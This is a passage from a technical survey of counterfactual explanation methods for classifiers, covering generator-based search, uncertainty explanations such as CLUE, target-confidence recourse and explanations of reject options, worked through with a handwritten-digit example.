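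Dombrowski and colleagues take the agreement between models as a sign that the edits are meaningful. The agreement is good evidence of plausibility, since an edit that works on several models probably reflects something about pedestrians or digits in general. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the first network did respond to the noise, and an engineer studying that network would miss this if the edits showed only changes that every network responds to.

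### Searching without the classifier's gradient

Newer methods replace the gradient search with *flow matching*, which trains a network to give a velocity at every point, so that following the velocities carries samples from one distribution to another. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the codes of a variational autoencoder. It follows the flow backwards under the class the classifier predicts, which removes information about that class from the code, and then forwards under the target class, which adds information about the target class. It does this in many small steps and runs the classifier after each.

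On handwritten digits, 98.7% of LeapFactual's images had the target label, compared with 83% for a gradient search that used the same autoencoder. The gradient search often stalled because the gradient became too small before the image reached the target class. LeapFactual needs only the classifier's answers, not its gradient, so in principle it can explain a human annotator's decisions. Cao and colleagues tried this on faces, using a pretrained image model in place of the annotator.

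They also offer a version they call reliable, which keeps adding information about the target class after the classifier's answer has changed, because the classifier's boundary between two classes may be in the wrong place and an image just across it may not really belong to the target class. They tested this with a galaxy classifier that was 81.1% accurate after training on a fifth of the available data. Adding a full set of ordinary counterfactuals to its training data lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. The extra changes are useful for improving a classifier but are a drawback when explaining one, because the classifier didn't need them to change its answer.

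In *CounterFlow*, Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) replace the search with one network that turns an image of any class directly into an image of any other. They train it on pairs of similar images that the classifier puts in different classes. To explain a new image, they follow the learned velocities from start to finish, and 99.6% of digits ended up in the target class. Along most of the paths they show, the classifier's answer changed early. They write that the rest of the path "makes the class change plausible rather than induces it". Someone who saw only the final image would overestimate how much had to change to switch the classifier's answer, and the first image after the switch would be a better guide.

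Both methods work with classes. Explaining a continuous quantity such as entropy or a hit score would presumably require dividing it into ranges and retraining the flow, whereas the gradient search works with any score that has a gradient. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) still uses the classifier's gradient, but applies it along the path by which a large pretrained model generates an image, instead of to a single code.

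### When the generator supplies the change

All these methods let something other than the classifier influence the explanation, and the matrix $JJ^{\top}$ shows how this can go wrong. Take again the digit redrawn with an open top and a thinner stroke, where the thinner stroke alone was enough. Let the first axis again be the openness of the top and let the second now be the thinness of the stroke. Suppose that, near this image, the score depends only on thinness, so its gradient is $(0,1)$. Suppose also that open-topped digits in the training data usually have thin strokes, and the generator has learned to change both together. Then $J$ is the column $(1,1)$, and

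$$JJ^{\top}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit opens the top as much as it thins the stroke, but the opening comes entirely from the generator. The finished image doesn't show that the two changes have different sources, and a clerk has less reason to suspect the 4 as it looks more natural.

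Altmeyer and colleagues propose a way to measure the problem. Since they define faithfulness by what the classifier has learned about the target class, they need examples of that. They get them by using the classifier itself as a generator. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly change the input to raise the raw score for the target class $t$, and add a little fresh noise each time:

$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j\mid t)+\epsilon\, r_j ,$$

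where the energy $E$ is minus the raw score, $r_j$ is random noise and $\epsilon$ is the step size. *Unfaithfulness* is the average distance from the counterfactual to a set of inputs made this way. *Implausibility* is the average distance to real training examples of the target class. Neither measure requires the true label of the input being explained.

They also propose a method, energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals (ECCCo), which searches the input directly and needs no separate generative model. It minimises a sum of four terms:

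- the classifier's loss for the target class
- the distance from the original
- the energy, which pulls the input towards what the classifier has learned about the class
- a penalty on uncertainty

The uncertainty term comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled data to list the classes that could reasonably apply to each input. The penalty grows with the length of the list.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared ECCCo with REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, and with the nearest-counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues. Lower numbers are better in both columns, and only numbers for the same data and model are comparable.

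| Data and model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, ordinary networks | Nearest | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| California housing, networks also trained to generate data | Nearest | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Handwritten digits, simple network | Nearest | 0.247 | 0.344 |
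| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.243 | 0.420 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Nearest | 0.249 | 0.335 |
| | REVISE | 0.248 | 0.301 |
| | ECCCo | 0.248 | 0.387 |

With ordinary networks on the housing data, ECCCo's counterfactuals were about 7% closer than REVISE's to what the classifier had learned, but more than three times as far from real examples. When the networks had also learned to generate realistic data, the two methods were about equally faithful and almost equally plausible. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what realistic inputs look like. An outside generator adds little when the classifier has learned this, and otherwise may hide the fact that it hasn't.

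The argument is convincing, but the results only partly support it. On digits the differences in unfaithfulness are tiny, and ECCCo and REVISE are tied for the convolutional network. REVISE also scored slightly better than the nearest counterfactual in three of the four comparisons, so by this measure the autoencoder did not generally make explanations less faithful than a plain search did. ECCCo also has a built-in advantage, because it minimises the same energy that produces the reference inputs. Finally, an average distance is too coarse to detect a particular change that the generator added, such as the open top.

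### Counterfactuals with no example behind them

A search without a generator can also mislead people, even on data with few variables. A classifier gives answers even in regions where it had no training data, and some of those answers are accidents of training. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same predicted class, and the classifier's prediction stays the same along the whole path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that contains no such example. In one of the paper's illustrations, a small random forest predicts one class in a square patch surrounded by the other class's region, although the patch contains no training examples of the class it predicts there.

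To find such pockets, they sampled many points around an input, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They kept the points that the classifier put in that other class and linked those that were close together into groups. They counted a group as unjustified if it didn't connect to a training example even after they widened the area. Across several small tabular datasets, between 29% and 81% of test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

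Existing search methods returned unjustified counterfactuals less often than this suggests. Laugel and colleagues tested three of them on the inputs most at risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The share of justified results was as low as 63% on the small iris dataset, but between 84% and 100% on data about house prices and criminal reoffending.

Whether an unjustified counterfactual is a bad explanation depends on who is using it. It accurately describes what the classifier does, so it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and an engineer looking for faults would want to see it. Laugel and colleagues consider a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation unconnected to any real case would be useless or dangerous. For images, though, their criterion would not replace a generator. They mention ongoing experiments suggesting that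 adversarial examples meet it, in which case the specks on the envelope could count as justified.

### The case for using a generator anyway

Defenders of latent search can reply that a faithful edit is of little use if nobody can interpret it. The specks show that the classifier is fragile, but almost any ordinary network is fragile in the same way on almost any image, so they explain very little about why this digit was classified as a 9. A generator restricts the edits to changes that could occur in real images, which are the images the classifier will be used on.

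*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which this restriction helped. A network detects ovarian follicles in images of rat tissue and classifies them as primordial or growing. Pathologists tell the two apart by counting layers of cells, since a primordial follicle has one and a growing follicle has several. Heat maps showed that the network was not using the layers but did not reveal what it used instead. Edits made with a flow changed the network's classification from primordial to growing by enlarging the follicles without adding a layer, which suggests that the network relied on size. A heat map can hardly show this, because it marks places in the image and size is not in any one place.

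The example has two weaknesses. Bender and colleagues blacked out the surroundings of each follicle to make the search easier and trained a new classifier on the resulting images, so the edits explain that classifier, not the original network. Also, if the flow changes size more readily than cell layers, its edits would favour larger follicles even if the classifier responded equally to both. Running the classifier on photographs of primordial follicles enlarged without a generator would show whether size alone changes its prediction.

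## Counterfactuals that make the model less uncertain

Uncertainty is the most direct substitute for a missing label, since anyone who can run the model can compute it. Antorán and colleagues explain uncertainty with a counterfactual method called CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations). Given an input on which the model is uncertain, CLUE looks for the smallest realistic change that would make the model certain. They recommend this over an ordinary explanation whenever uncertainty is high, because an uncertain prediction may depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, than on anything in the input. For the envelope, the edited image would show which part of the digit makes the classifier uncertain.

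### How CLUE works

CLUE searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder for the code that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=H\big(y\mid g(z)\big)+\lambda_x\,\lVert g(z)-x_0\rVert_1+\lambda_y\, d_y ,$$

where $g(z)$ is the decoded image and $x_0$ the original. The first term is the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the decoded image. The second adds up the absolute changes in all the pixels, which encourages edits that leave most of the image alone. The third, $d_y$, measures how far the prediction has moved from the original one. Antorán and colleagues gave it a weight of zero in their main experiments, so the predicted class was free to change. They chose $\lambda_x$ for each dataset so that the first two terms were of similar size.

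The classifier is a Bayesian neural network. For handwritten digits, Antorán and colleagues averaged its predictions over 300 stored settings of the weights. CLUE encodes the original image, using 20 numbers for a digit, and then adjusts the code by gradient descent to reduce $\mathcal{L}$. It takes between three and 35 steps, stopping early if three in a row each reduce $\mathcal{L}$ by less than 1% of its starting value. The explanation is the image decoded from the final code.

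"Getting a CLUE" applies CLUE only to roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test inputs. For digits, the threshold was an entropy of 0.5, which the envelope example exceeds.

To display the result, they subtract the original image from the edited one and multiply each difference by its own absolute value. A pixel that changed by 0.8 then shows as 0.64 and one that changed by 0.1 as only 0.01, so most of the faint blur from the autoencoder disappears. This keeps the sign of each difference, so the map shows separately where to add ink and where to remove it. LIME and SHAP can only score what is already in the image, but CLUE can show that adding a missing stroke would make the model less uncertain. For tabular data, they highlight every category that changed and every number that moved by at least 15 percentile points.

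### Certainty about either digit

The entropy of the prediction for the envelope is 0.87 nats. If an edit opens the top of the digit and the classifier then gives 0.98 to 4, 0.01 to 9 and 0.01 to the other eight digits combined, the entropy drops to 0.13. If a different edit closes the top and the classifier gives 0.98 to 9 and 0.01 to 4, the entropy is also 0.13. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which digits have them, so a low value is no evidence that the most probable digit is the right one.

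The search still has a preference between the two. If $a_k$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$, the entropy falls as that score rises at the rate

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial a_k}=p_k\,(\log p_k+H).$$

For the envelope, raising a digit's score lowers the entropy at a rate of 0.111 for the 9, 0.031 for the 4 and −0.018 for each of the other digits. The quickest way to lower the entropy is therefore to raise the scores of the 9 and the 4, the 9's by 3.6 times as much, and lower the rest. Following the gradient on the outputs raises the leading class's score the most, whether or not that class is correct.

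But CLUE changes the outputs only through the code, so the autoencoder can reverse this preference. Suppose one number in the code affects only the score for 9 and another affects only the score for 4. A gradient step changes each score in proportion to the square of its number's effect, so the 4 would gain on the 9 if its number had more than about 1.9 times the effect of the 9's number. A search could therefore end at a confident 4 because opening the top of the digit takes a smaller change in the code than closing it.

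Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, ran CLUE on uncertain digits that people had labelled as 4s. The classifier labelled 13% of the edited images as something other than 4. Giving $d_y$ a positive weight makes such changes of class rarer. Antorán and colleagues found that, with a weight of about 0.7, the classifier made fewer errors on the edited digits than on the originals. They saw no such gain on their other datasets, so the class of the edited input is not a reliable guess at the true label.

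Total entropy also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the edit has removed. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the usual way to split it for a group of networks. The aleatoric part is the average of the networks' individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the rest. If every network gives the envelope the same probabilities, all 0.867 nats are aleatoric. In the earlier example of networks that split evenly between a confident 9 and a confident 4, 0.364 nats are aleatoric and 0.503 are epistemic. CLUE works with any differentiable measure of uncertainty, so a user can lower one part alone.

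Sokol and colleagues add that every such estimate depends on the kind of model. A linear classifier becomes more certain the further an input lies from the boundary between the classes, even in a region with no training data. An edit could therefore remove such a model's uncertainty just by moving the input far from the training data. CLUE's autoencoder and distance penalty both discourage such edits.

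### Real ambiguity or a weakness in the classifier

Adding a few specks to an image of a digit can make a classifier certain without making the digit any clearer. To distinguish such an edit from a useful one, we need to know how ambiguous each image is, which nobody knows for real data. Antorán and colleagues therefore created artificial data whose ambiguity they knew.

They trained a generative model on the inputs and labels of a real dataset and treated it as the true source of the data. They drew artificial labelled examples from it and used them to train a new classifier and a new autoencoder for CLUE. Then they drew more examples, produced counterfactuals for the uncertain ones, and used the generative model to compute the true probability of each label for every counterfactual. If an edit resolves a real ambiguity, the entropy of these true probabilities falls too. If the edit exploits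 a weakness in the classifier, the true probabilities should hardly change, because the generative model is unlikely to have the same weakness.

This works for aleatoric uncertainty but not for epistemic uncertainty, which is a property of the classifier and has no true value in the data. For epistemic uncertainty, they instead measured how much the classifier's error fell, treating the generative model's most probable label as correct.

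They compared CLUE with two other methods. *Local sensitivity* changes the input in a single step, in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. *U-FIDO*, which they adapted from an earlier method for scoring features, searches for a small set of features to hide and replaces them with values that a generative model predicts from the other features. Each method can remove more uncertainty by making larger changes, so they tried a range of settings for each one and converted its best compromise between uncertainty removed and size of change to a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A method that left every input unchanged would score 0.71.

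| Dataset (number of features) | Uncertainty | Local sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students' grades (4) | Epistemic | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Criminal reoffending (7) | Epistemic | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | Epistemic | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit card default (23) | Epistemic | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
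| | Aleatoric | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | Epistemic | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | Aleatoric | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

CLUE had the best score in four of the ten comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. It was clearly ahead on digits, the only images in the test. U-FIDO did better than CLUE on the data about law students' grades, which has just four features, and CLUE came last for aleatoric uncertainty on the wine data. For epistemic uncertainty on the reoffending data, no method scored better than leaving the input unchanged.

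In a second comparison, Antorán and colleagues measured how much less probable the edited input was under the generative model, instead of its distance from the original. They write that CLUE was best in eight of ten tasks, but the scores they report show six wins, one tie and three losses.

The results for local sensitivity show why the artificial data were useful. On real digits, where the classifier's own entropy was the only available measure, local sensitivity lowered it by 0.60 on average, nearly as much as CLUE's 0.63. On artificial digits, its scores were 0.66 and 0.68, hardly better than making no edit. Its changes apparently made the classifier more certain without making the digits much clearer.

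The test is biased, though. Its artificial data come from a kind of variational autoencoder, so they should be easier than real data for another variational autoencoder, such as CLUE's, to learn. The test also rewards plausibility more than faithfulness. If a classifier is uncertain because of specks that a person would ignore, removing them is a faithful explanation, but the edit gets no credit because the true ambiguity stays the same.

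### When the autoencoder removes the uncertainty

The entropy can fall before the search starts. Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain digits through autoencoders of different capacities and found that those with very short codes removed much of the uncertainty just by reconstructing the image. A short code can't store unusual details, so the reconstruction is a more ordinary digit. CLUE then highlights whatever the autoencoder could not reproduce. If the digit on the envelope has a small flourish at the bottom, the map may mark it even if it doesn't affect the classifier's output. Squaring the differences for display hides faint blur, but a missing flourish still shows.

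With larger autoencoders, more of the uncertainty remained after reconstruction and the edits became smaller, while the final entropy stayed about the same. Ley and colleagues noticed the same problem. Their shorter codes gave blurrier digits with lower entropy, and also a greater variety of explanations, which they attributed to the poor reconstructions.

One can allow for this by also measuring the entropy of the reconstruction. Suppose it were 0.30 for the envelope, whose entropy fell from 0.87 to 0.13 overall. The autoencoder would then account for 0.57 of the total fall of 0.74, and the search for only 0.17. Only the search's share would help much in identifying which changes the classifier responds to.

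In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2025), this effect is large enough to serve as a method of its own. Pohland and Tomlin compute a *competency* score by multiplying the classifier's highest probability by the estimated probability that the image resembles the training data, and they calibrate the score to match the classifier's accuracy. They took 600 low-scoring images from a simulated lunar landscape and 600 of German speed-limit signs, each with one of six known problems, such as noise, poor contrast or an object missing from the training data.

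| Method | High score reached: lunar / signs | Visible change: lunar / signs |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the pixels | 80% / 98% | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Reconstruction only | 89% / 75% | 0.59 / 0.49 |
| Search on the latent code | 98% / 100% | 0.59 / 0.47 |

The latent search succeeded more often than reconstruction alone, but its images looked no more different from the originals than the reconstructions did, so nearly all the visible change came from the autoencoder. The competency score contributes to this because it measures an image's resemblance to the training data by how well the same autoencoder reconstructs it, and the autoencoder should easily reconstruct an image it has just produced. The pixel search avoided this problem, but its sign images were less realistic than the defective originals.

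### Several explanations for one input

CLUE's objective usually has many local minima, so different starting points can lead to different explanations. Antorán and colleagues added a little random noise to the starting code and repeated the search. In the reoffending data, the model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one previous conviction. It became certain when one search changed the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the previous conviction. It also became certain when another search changed her to a man aged between 25 and 45 and left the criminal record unchanged. A further search failed to lower the uncertainty enough. Seeing only one of the two successful explanations would give an incomplete idea of why the model was uncertain.

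Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) make this search more systematic in *δ-CLUE*. They start from many random points within a distance δ of the original code and, whenever a step leaves that region, move the code back to its edge. They tested this on the eight digits their classifier was most uncertain about, with 100 searches per digit and values of δ from 0.5 to 3.5. Small regions usually contained explanations of only one class. Larger regions contained more classes and explanations with lower entropy, but the images were further from the originals. One digit could become either a confident 7 or a confident 9. One would expect a similar result for the envelope with 4 and 9.

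Ley and colleagues also turn such a set of explanations into new class probabilities. They score each explanation by combining its entropy and distance, find the lowest score for each class, and weight the class by one over the square of that score. If the lowest scores for the envelope were 1.0 for a confident 9 and 1.2 for a confident 4, the weights would be 1 and 0.69, or 59% and 41%. These probabilities usefully summarize how close the image is to each digit, but the distances depend on the autoencoder as well as the classifier. The calculation is shown for only one misclassified digit, which is too little evidence to tell whether the new probabilities are more accurate than the old ones.

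A hundred searches produce many near-duplicates. The variant ∇-CLUE runs $k$ searches together and rewards them for ending in different places:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,\dots,z_k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i)-\lambda_D\,D(z_1,\dots,z_k).$$

The diversity $D$ is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between two codes. If two searches end at the same code, every entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. If the codes are a distance of 1 apart, the determinant is $1-(1/2)^2=0.75$, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.94. Rewarding $D$ therefore separates near-duplicates much more than it pushes distant codes further apart. With ten searches per input, a larger $\lambda_D$ improved almost every other measure of diversity but raised entropy slightly. A simpler version, which ran the searches one after another and penalised closeness to earlier results,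 made the explanations less diverse.

### One change for a whole group

Someone auditing a classifier may want to know what makes it uncertain about 4s in general. GLAM-CLUE, also by Ley and colleagues, learns a single shift $\theta$ that turns the codes of 4s the classifier is uncertain about into codes of 4s it is certain about. Training minimises the average squared distance between each shifted, decoded image and the nearest image in a set of 4s the classifier is certain about, plus a penalty on the size of the shift. The method worked better when Ley and colleagues built this set from CLUEs they had already made for the uncertain training digits, rather than from ordinary training examples.

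Explaining a new digit then takes one addition and one decoding, which took 0.024 seconds on average, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. Learning the shift took 17.6 seconds, so the method saves time overall from the fourth image onwards, not counting the time needed to make the training CLUEs. The classifier labelled 98% of the results as 4, compared with 87% of CLUE's. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) also replaces the search with a generator that needs only one pass, and trains it so that the counterfactuals hold for a range of plausible models.

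GLAM-CLUE needs a label again to reach its higher figure. The shift turns uncertain 4s into certain 4s, so someone has to decide that the image is a 4 before applying the shift. When the class is unknown, Ley and colleagues suggest trying the shifts for every class, or for the classifier's top few, and keeping the best result. For the envelope, those would be the shifts for 9 and 4. A single shift also fits badly when the model is uncertain about a group for several unrelated reasons. They suggest either splitting such a group or learning a more complex change, though the complex change would be harder to read as a summary.

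### Choosing how confident the model should become

CLUE users can't specify how certain the model should become or about which class. That is fine for finding the source of the uncertainty, but an applicant who wants a loan needs a particular answer, and a bank may require more than a bare majority of the probability. In Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, the user sets the confidence as well as the class. The method, TRUST, solves

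$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad |M(x')-\tau|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $M(x')$ is the probability of the wanted class, $\tau$ the target confidence and $\epsilon$ a tolerance, which they set to 0.1.

They call this the first counterfactual objective in which the user specifies the confidence, but Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) had already let the user choose a target class and a minimum confidence in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*. Their method repeatedly changes the one pixel with the most influence on the target class until the average prediction of several networks passes the minimum. It has no separate term for uncertainty, because they prove that an input with a probability of 1 for the target class also has the lowest possible entropy. Low entropy alone doesn't guarantee the target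 class, since a probability of 1 for any other class gives the same entropy. This is why CLUE can turn the envelope into either digit.

Schut and colleagues use no generative model either. They expect a group of networks to agree only on inputs that resemble the training data, so high average confidence should keep the edits realistic. On digits, their edits scored better for realism than those of an adversarial attack (0.98 against 1.11, where lower is better), but changed the image well over twice as much. The strokes were also less smooth than real handwriting.

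TRUST differs mainly in its classifier, a *probabilistic Tsetlin machine*, which consists of many logical rules that vote for a class. The conditions in each rule are uncertain, so the machine samples them again for every prediction. This model has no useful gradient, so the search uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries an input, records the distance and confidence, and uses all the results so far to choose the next input. Each search tries 300 inputs.

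The rules can show why one counterfactual is safer than another. In one dataset, the model predicts whether patients survived for five years after breast cancer surgery. For a patient aged 56 with nine affected lymph nodes, a target of 0.50 led to a counterfactual with four affected nodes, and a target of 0.85 led to one with two affected nodes. Both satisfy an important rule for survival, which requires an age of at most 73 and at most four affected nodes. But the limit in this rule has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening to three nodes, and then only the second counterfactual would still satisfy it. Patients can't change how many nodes are affected, so these counterfactuals help explain the model but can't be used as advice to patients.

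Abeyrathna and colleagues tested both targets on ten inputs from each of four small datasets. Stability is the share of slightly altered copies of a counterfactual that keep the wanted class.

| Dataset | Target | Confidence reached | Distance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Artificial, 5 features | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
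| | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Iris flowers | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Cancer survival | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

On the first three datasets, the higher target made the counterfactuals much more stable, sometimes without making the edits longer. The results for the lower target are less convincing. With a tolerance of 0.1, a confidence of 0.42 counts as reaching 0.50, although the model still favours the other class. On the cancer data, the search missed the target of 0.50 altogether, and its edits were nearly three times as long as those for the higher target, which gave about the same confidence. Abeyrathna and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the best answer, assuming that confidence changes continuously with the input. But their classifier converts each feature into yes-or-no conditions, so its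 confidence changes in jumps.

Other recent methods provide guarantees about the certainty of a counterfactual. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require high confidence and little variation between plausible models, so that the counterfactual is likely to remain valid after retraining. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, use conformal prediction to keep counterfactuals out of uncertain regions. The usual conformal guarantee assumes that new inputs arise in the same way as the labelled ones used for calibration. Counterfactuals violate this assumption because they are chosen by a search, so Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues developed a version with guarantees for separate regions of the input space.

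A target confidence also means little unless the model is calibrated, as Abeyrathna and colleagues acknowledge. In a neural network with two classes, a confidence of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.73 between the raw scores. Temperature scaling with a constant of 2 raises the required gap to 3.47, so the applicant would have to change more to reach 0.85 for the same decision.

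## Explaining why a model declined to answer

Because misdirected items cost the postal service money, it may prefer that the classifier give no answer when its certainty is low and leave the envelope to a clerk. A rule that does this is a *reject option*. It compares a certainty score $r(x)$, such as the model's confidence, with a threshold $\theta$:

$$h'(x)=\begin{cases}h(x) & \text{if } r(x)\ge\theta,\\ \text{decline} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

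where $h(x)$ is the predicted class.

The right threshold depends on how large the penalty for declining is compared with the penalty for a mistake, a trade-off that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. In nearly all their experiments in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) set the penalty for declining at 0.24, where a mistake counts as 1. If confidence is calibrated, the expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the confidence, so the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 0.76. Its confidence for the envelope is well below this, at 0.52. Setting the threshold requires labelled examples, because someone has to count the mistakes, but applying it to a new envelope does not.

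Certainty is continuous, but the rule has only two outcomes, "answered" and "declined", so its decision is easy to explain with a counterfactual. For a declined input, the only possible target is "answered", so nobody has to choose a target from ten digits. The threshold also determines how far the edit must go, whereas CLUE doesn't let users specify that distance.

Suppose a linear classifier tells 4s from 9s by three measurements between 0 and 1: how open the top is, how curved the left side is, and how much the digit slants. It computes the score

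$$s = 4\cdot\text{openness}-2\cdot\text{curve}+\text{slant}-1$$

and outputs 4 if $s$ is above 1, 9 if $s$ is below −1, and nothing in between. The digit on the envelope has an openness of 0.3, a curve of 0.4 and a slant of 0.4. Its score is −0.2, so the classifier declines. Openness has the largest weight, so changing it is the quickest way to get an answer. Closing the top to just under 0.1 gives a 9, and opening it to just over 0.6 gives a 4. The first change is smaller, which makes it the nearest counterfactual.

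### Prototype classifiers

Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, computed such counterfactuals for models that represent each class by one or more *prototypes*. These are typical points learned from labelled examples, and a new input gets the class of the nearest one. The counterfactual solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(x')\ge\theta .$$

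As in CLUE, adding up the absolute changes favours edits that leave most features alone.

They treat three certainty measures. Let $d^+$ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype $p_+$, and $d^-$ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of a different class, $p_-$. *Relative similarity* and *distance to the decision boundary* are then

$$r_{\text{sim}}=\frac{d^- - d^+}{d^- + d^+},\qquad r_{\text{dist}}=\frac{|d^+ - d^-|}{2\lVert p_+-p_-\rVert^2}.$$

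The third measure is the probability of the most probable class, estimated by training a separate prototype model for every pair of classes and combining the results.

The first two measures can disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose inputs have a single feature, with the prototype for 9 at 0 and the prototype for 4 at 10. An input at 4.8 is nearly halfway between them and has a relative similarity of 0.08. An input at −20 is on the side of the 9 but far from both prototypes, and its relative similarity is only 0.38. With a relative similarity threshold of 0.5, the classifier declines both. The nearest counterfactual for the first is at 3.66, further from the midpoint, and the nearest for the second is at −13.66, closer to the prototypes. Distance to the boundary is 0.02 at 4.8 but 2.5 at −20, five times its value at the prototype for 9. A reject option based on distance to the boundary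 would let the model answer far from its training data, a weakness that Sokol and colleagues point out in linear classifiers.

Computing the counterfactual exactly would be easy if one knew which prototype would be nearest to it. Artelt and colleagues therefore try each prototype in turn. For relative similarity, the condition $r(x')\ge\theta$ becomes

$$(1-\theta)\,d(x',p_j)\;\ge\;(1+\theta)\,d(x',p_+)$$

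for every prototype $p_j$ of another class. This gives a convex problem, which has no inferior local minima in which a search could get stuck. They solve one such problem per prototype and keep the closest result. For distance to the boundary, the squared terms cancel and the problem is linear, which is easier still. The probability measure has no such structure. A general-purpose search found valid counterfactuals for only 40% to 45% of inputs on three of four datasets, so they also developed a convex approximation, whose results are valid but may not be the closest.

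To test the explanations, they added random noise to 30% of the features and selected the inputs that the classifier answered without the noise but declined with it. They then measured what share of the noisy features each counterfactual changed. The table gives the average number of features changed, followed by this share.

| Data (features) | Relative similarity | Distance to boundary | Probability | Nearest answered training example |
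|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 5.7 / 1.00 | 2.8 / 0.72 | 12.7 / 1.00 | 13.0 / 1.00 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 12.7 / 0.99 | 4.2 / 0.45 | 26.0 / 1.00 | 30.0 / 1.00 |
| Prenatal screening (18) | 4.4 / 0.98 | 2.1 / 0.63 | 12.6 / 0.94 | 11.0 / 1.00 |
| Fibrosis (12) | 4.1 / 0.96 | 1.9 / 0.62 | 11.5 / 0.75 | 12.0 / 1.00 |

The share of noisy features found means little without the last column, because a counterfactual that changes every feature will include all the noisy ones. Replacing the input with the nearest training example that the classifier would answer finds every noisy feature mostly in this way. The results for relative similarity are much better evidence, since those counterfactuals changed less than half of the features and still included nearly all the noisy ones. With the probability measure, counterfactuals changed 11.5 of the 12 features in the fibrosis data and found only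 75% of the noisy ones, which is no better than chance. These comparisons are rough, because inputs with added noise may need more changes than the average declined input.

A counterfactual can miss a noisy feature and still describe the reject option correctly. If undoing the noise in two features is enough to pass the threshold, the smallest change leaves the other features alone. Artelt and colleagues also point out that correlated features can substitute for one another, so a sparse counterfactual may change a feature that had no noise.

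### Explaining an approximation of the rule

The method above works only for prototype models. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022) removed this restriction with an approach similar to LIME. They sample points around the declined input, record whether the model answers or declines each one, and fit a small decision tree to the results. The counterfactual is the nearest input that the tree predicts the model would answer. This requires no access to the certainty score.

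Their experiments used a reject option based on conformal prediction. It scores each possible label by subtracting the label's probability from the highest probability of any other class. For the envelope, 9 scores −0.07 and 4 scores 0.07. It then compares each score with the scores of labelled calibration examples, computed for their true labels. If 5 out of 99 examples score −0.07 or more, the label 9 gets a value of 5/100, or 0.05. The largest value across all labels is the *credibility* of the prediction, and the model declines to answer if the credibility is below the threshold.

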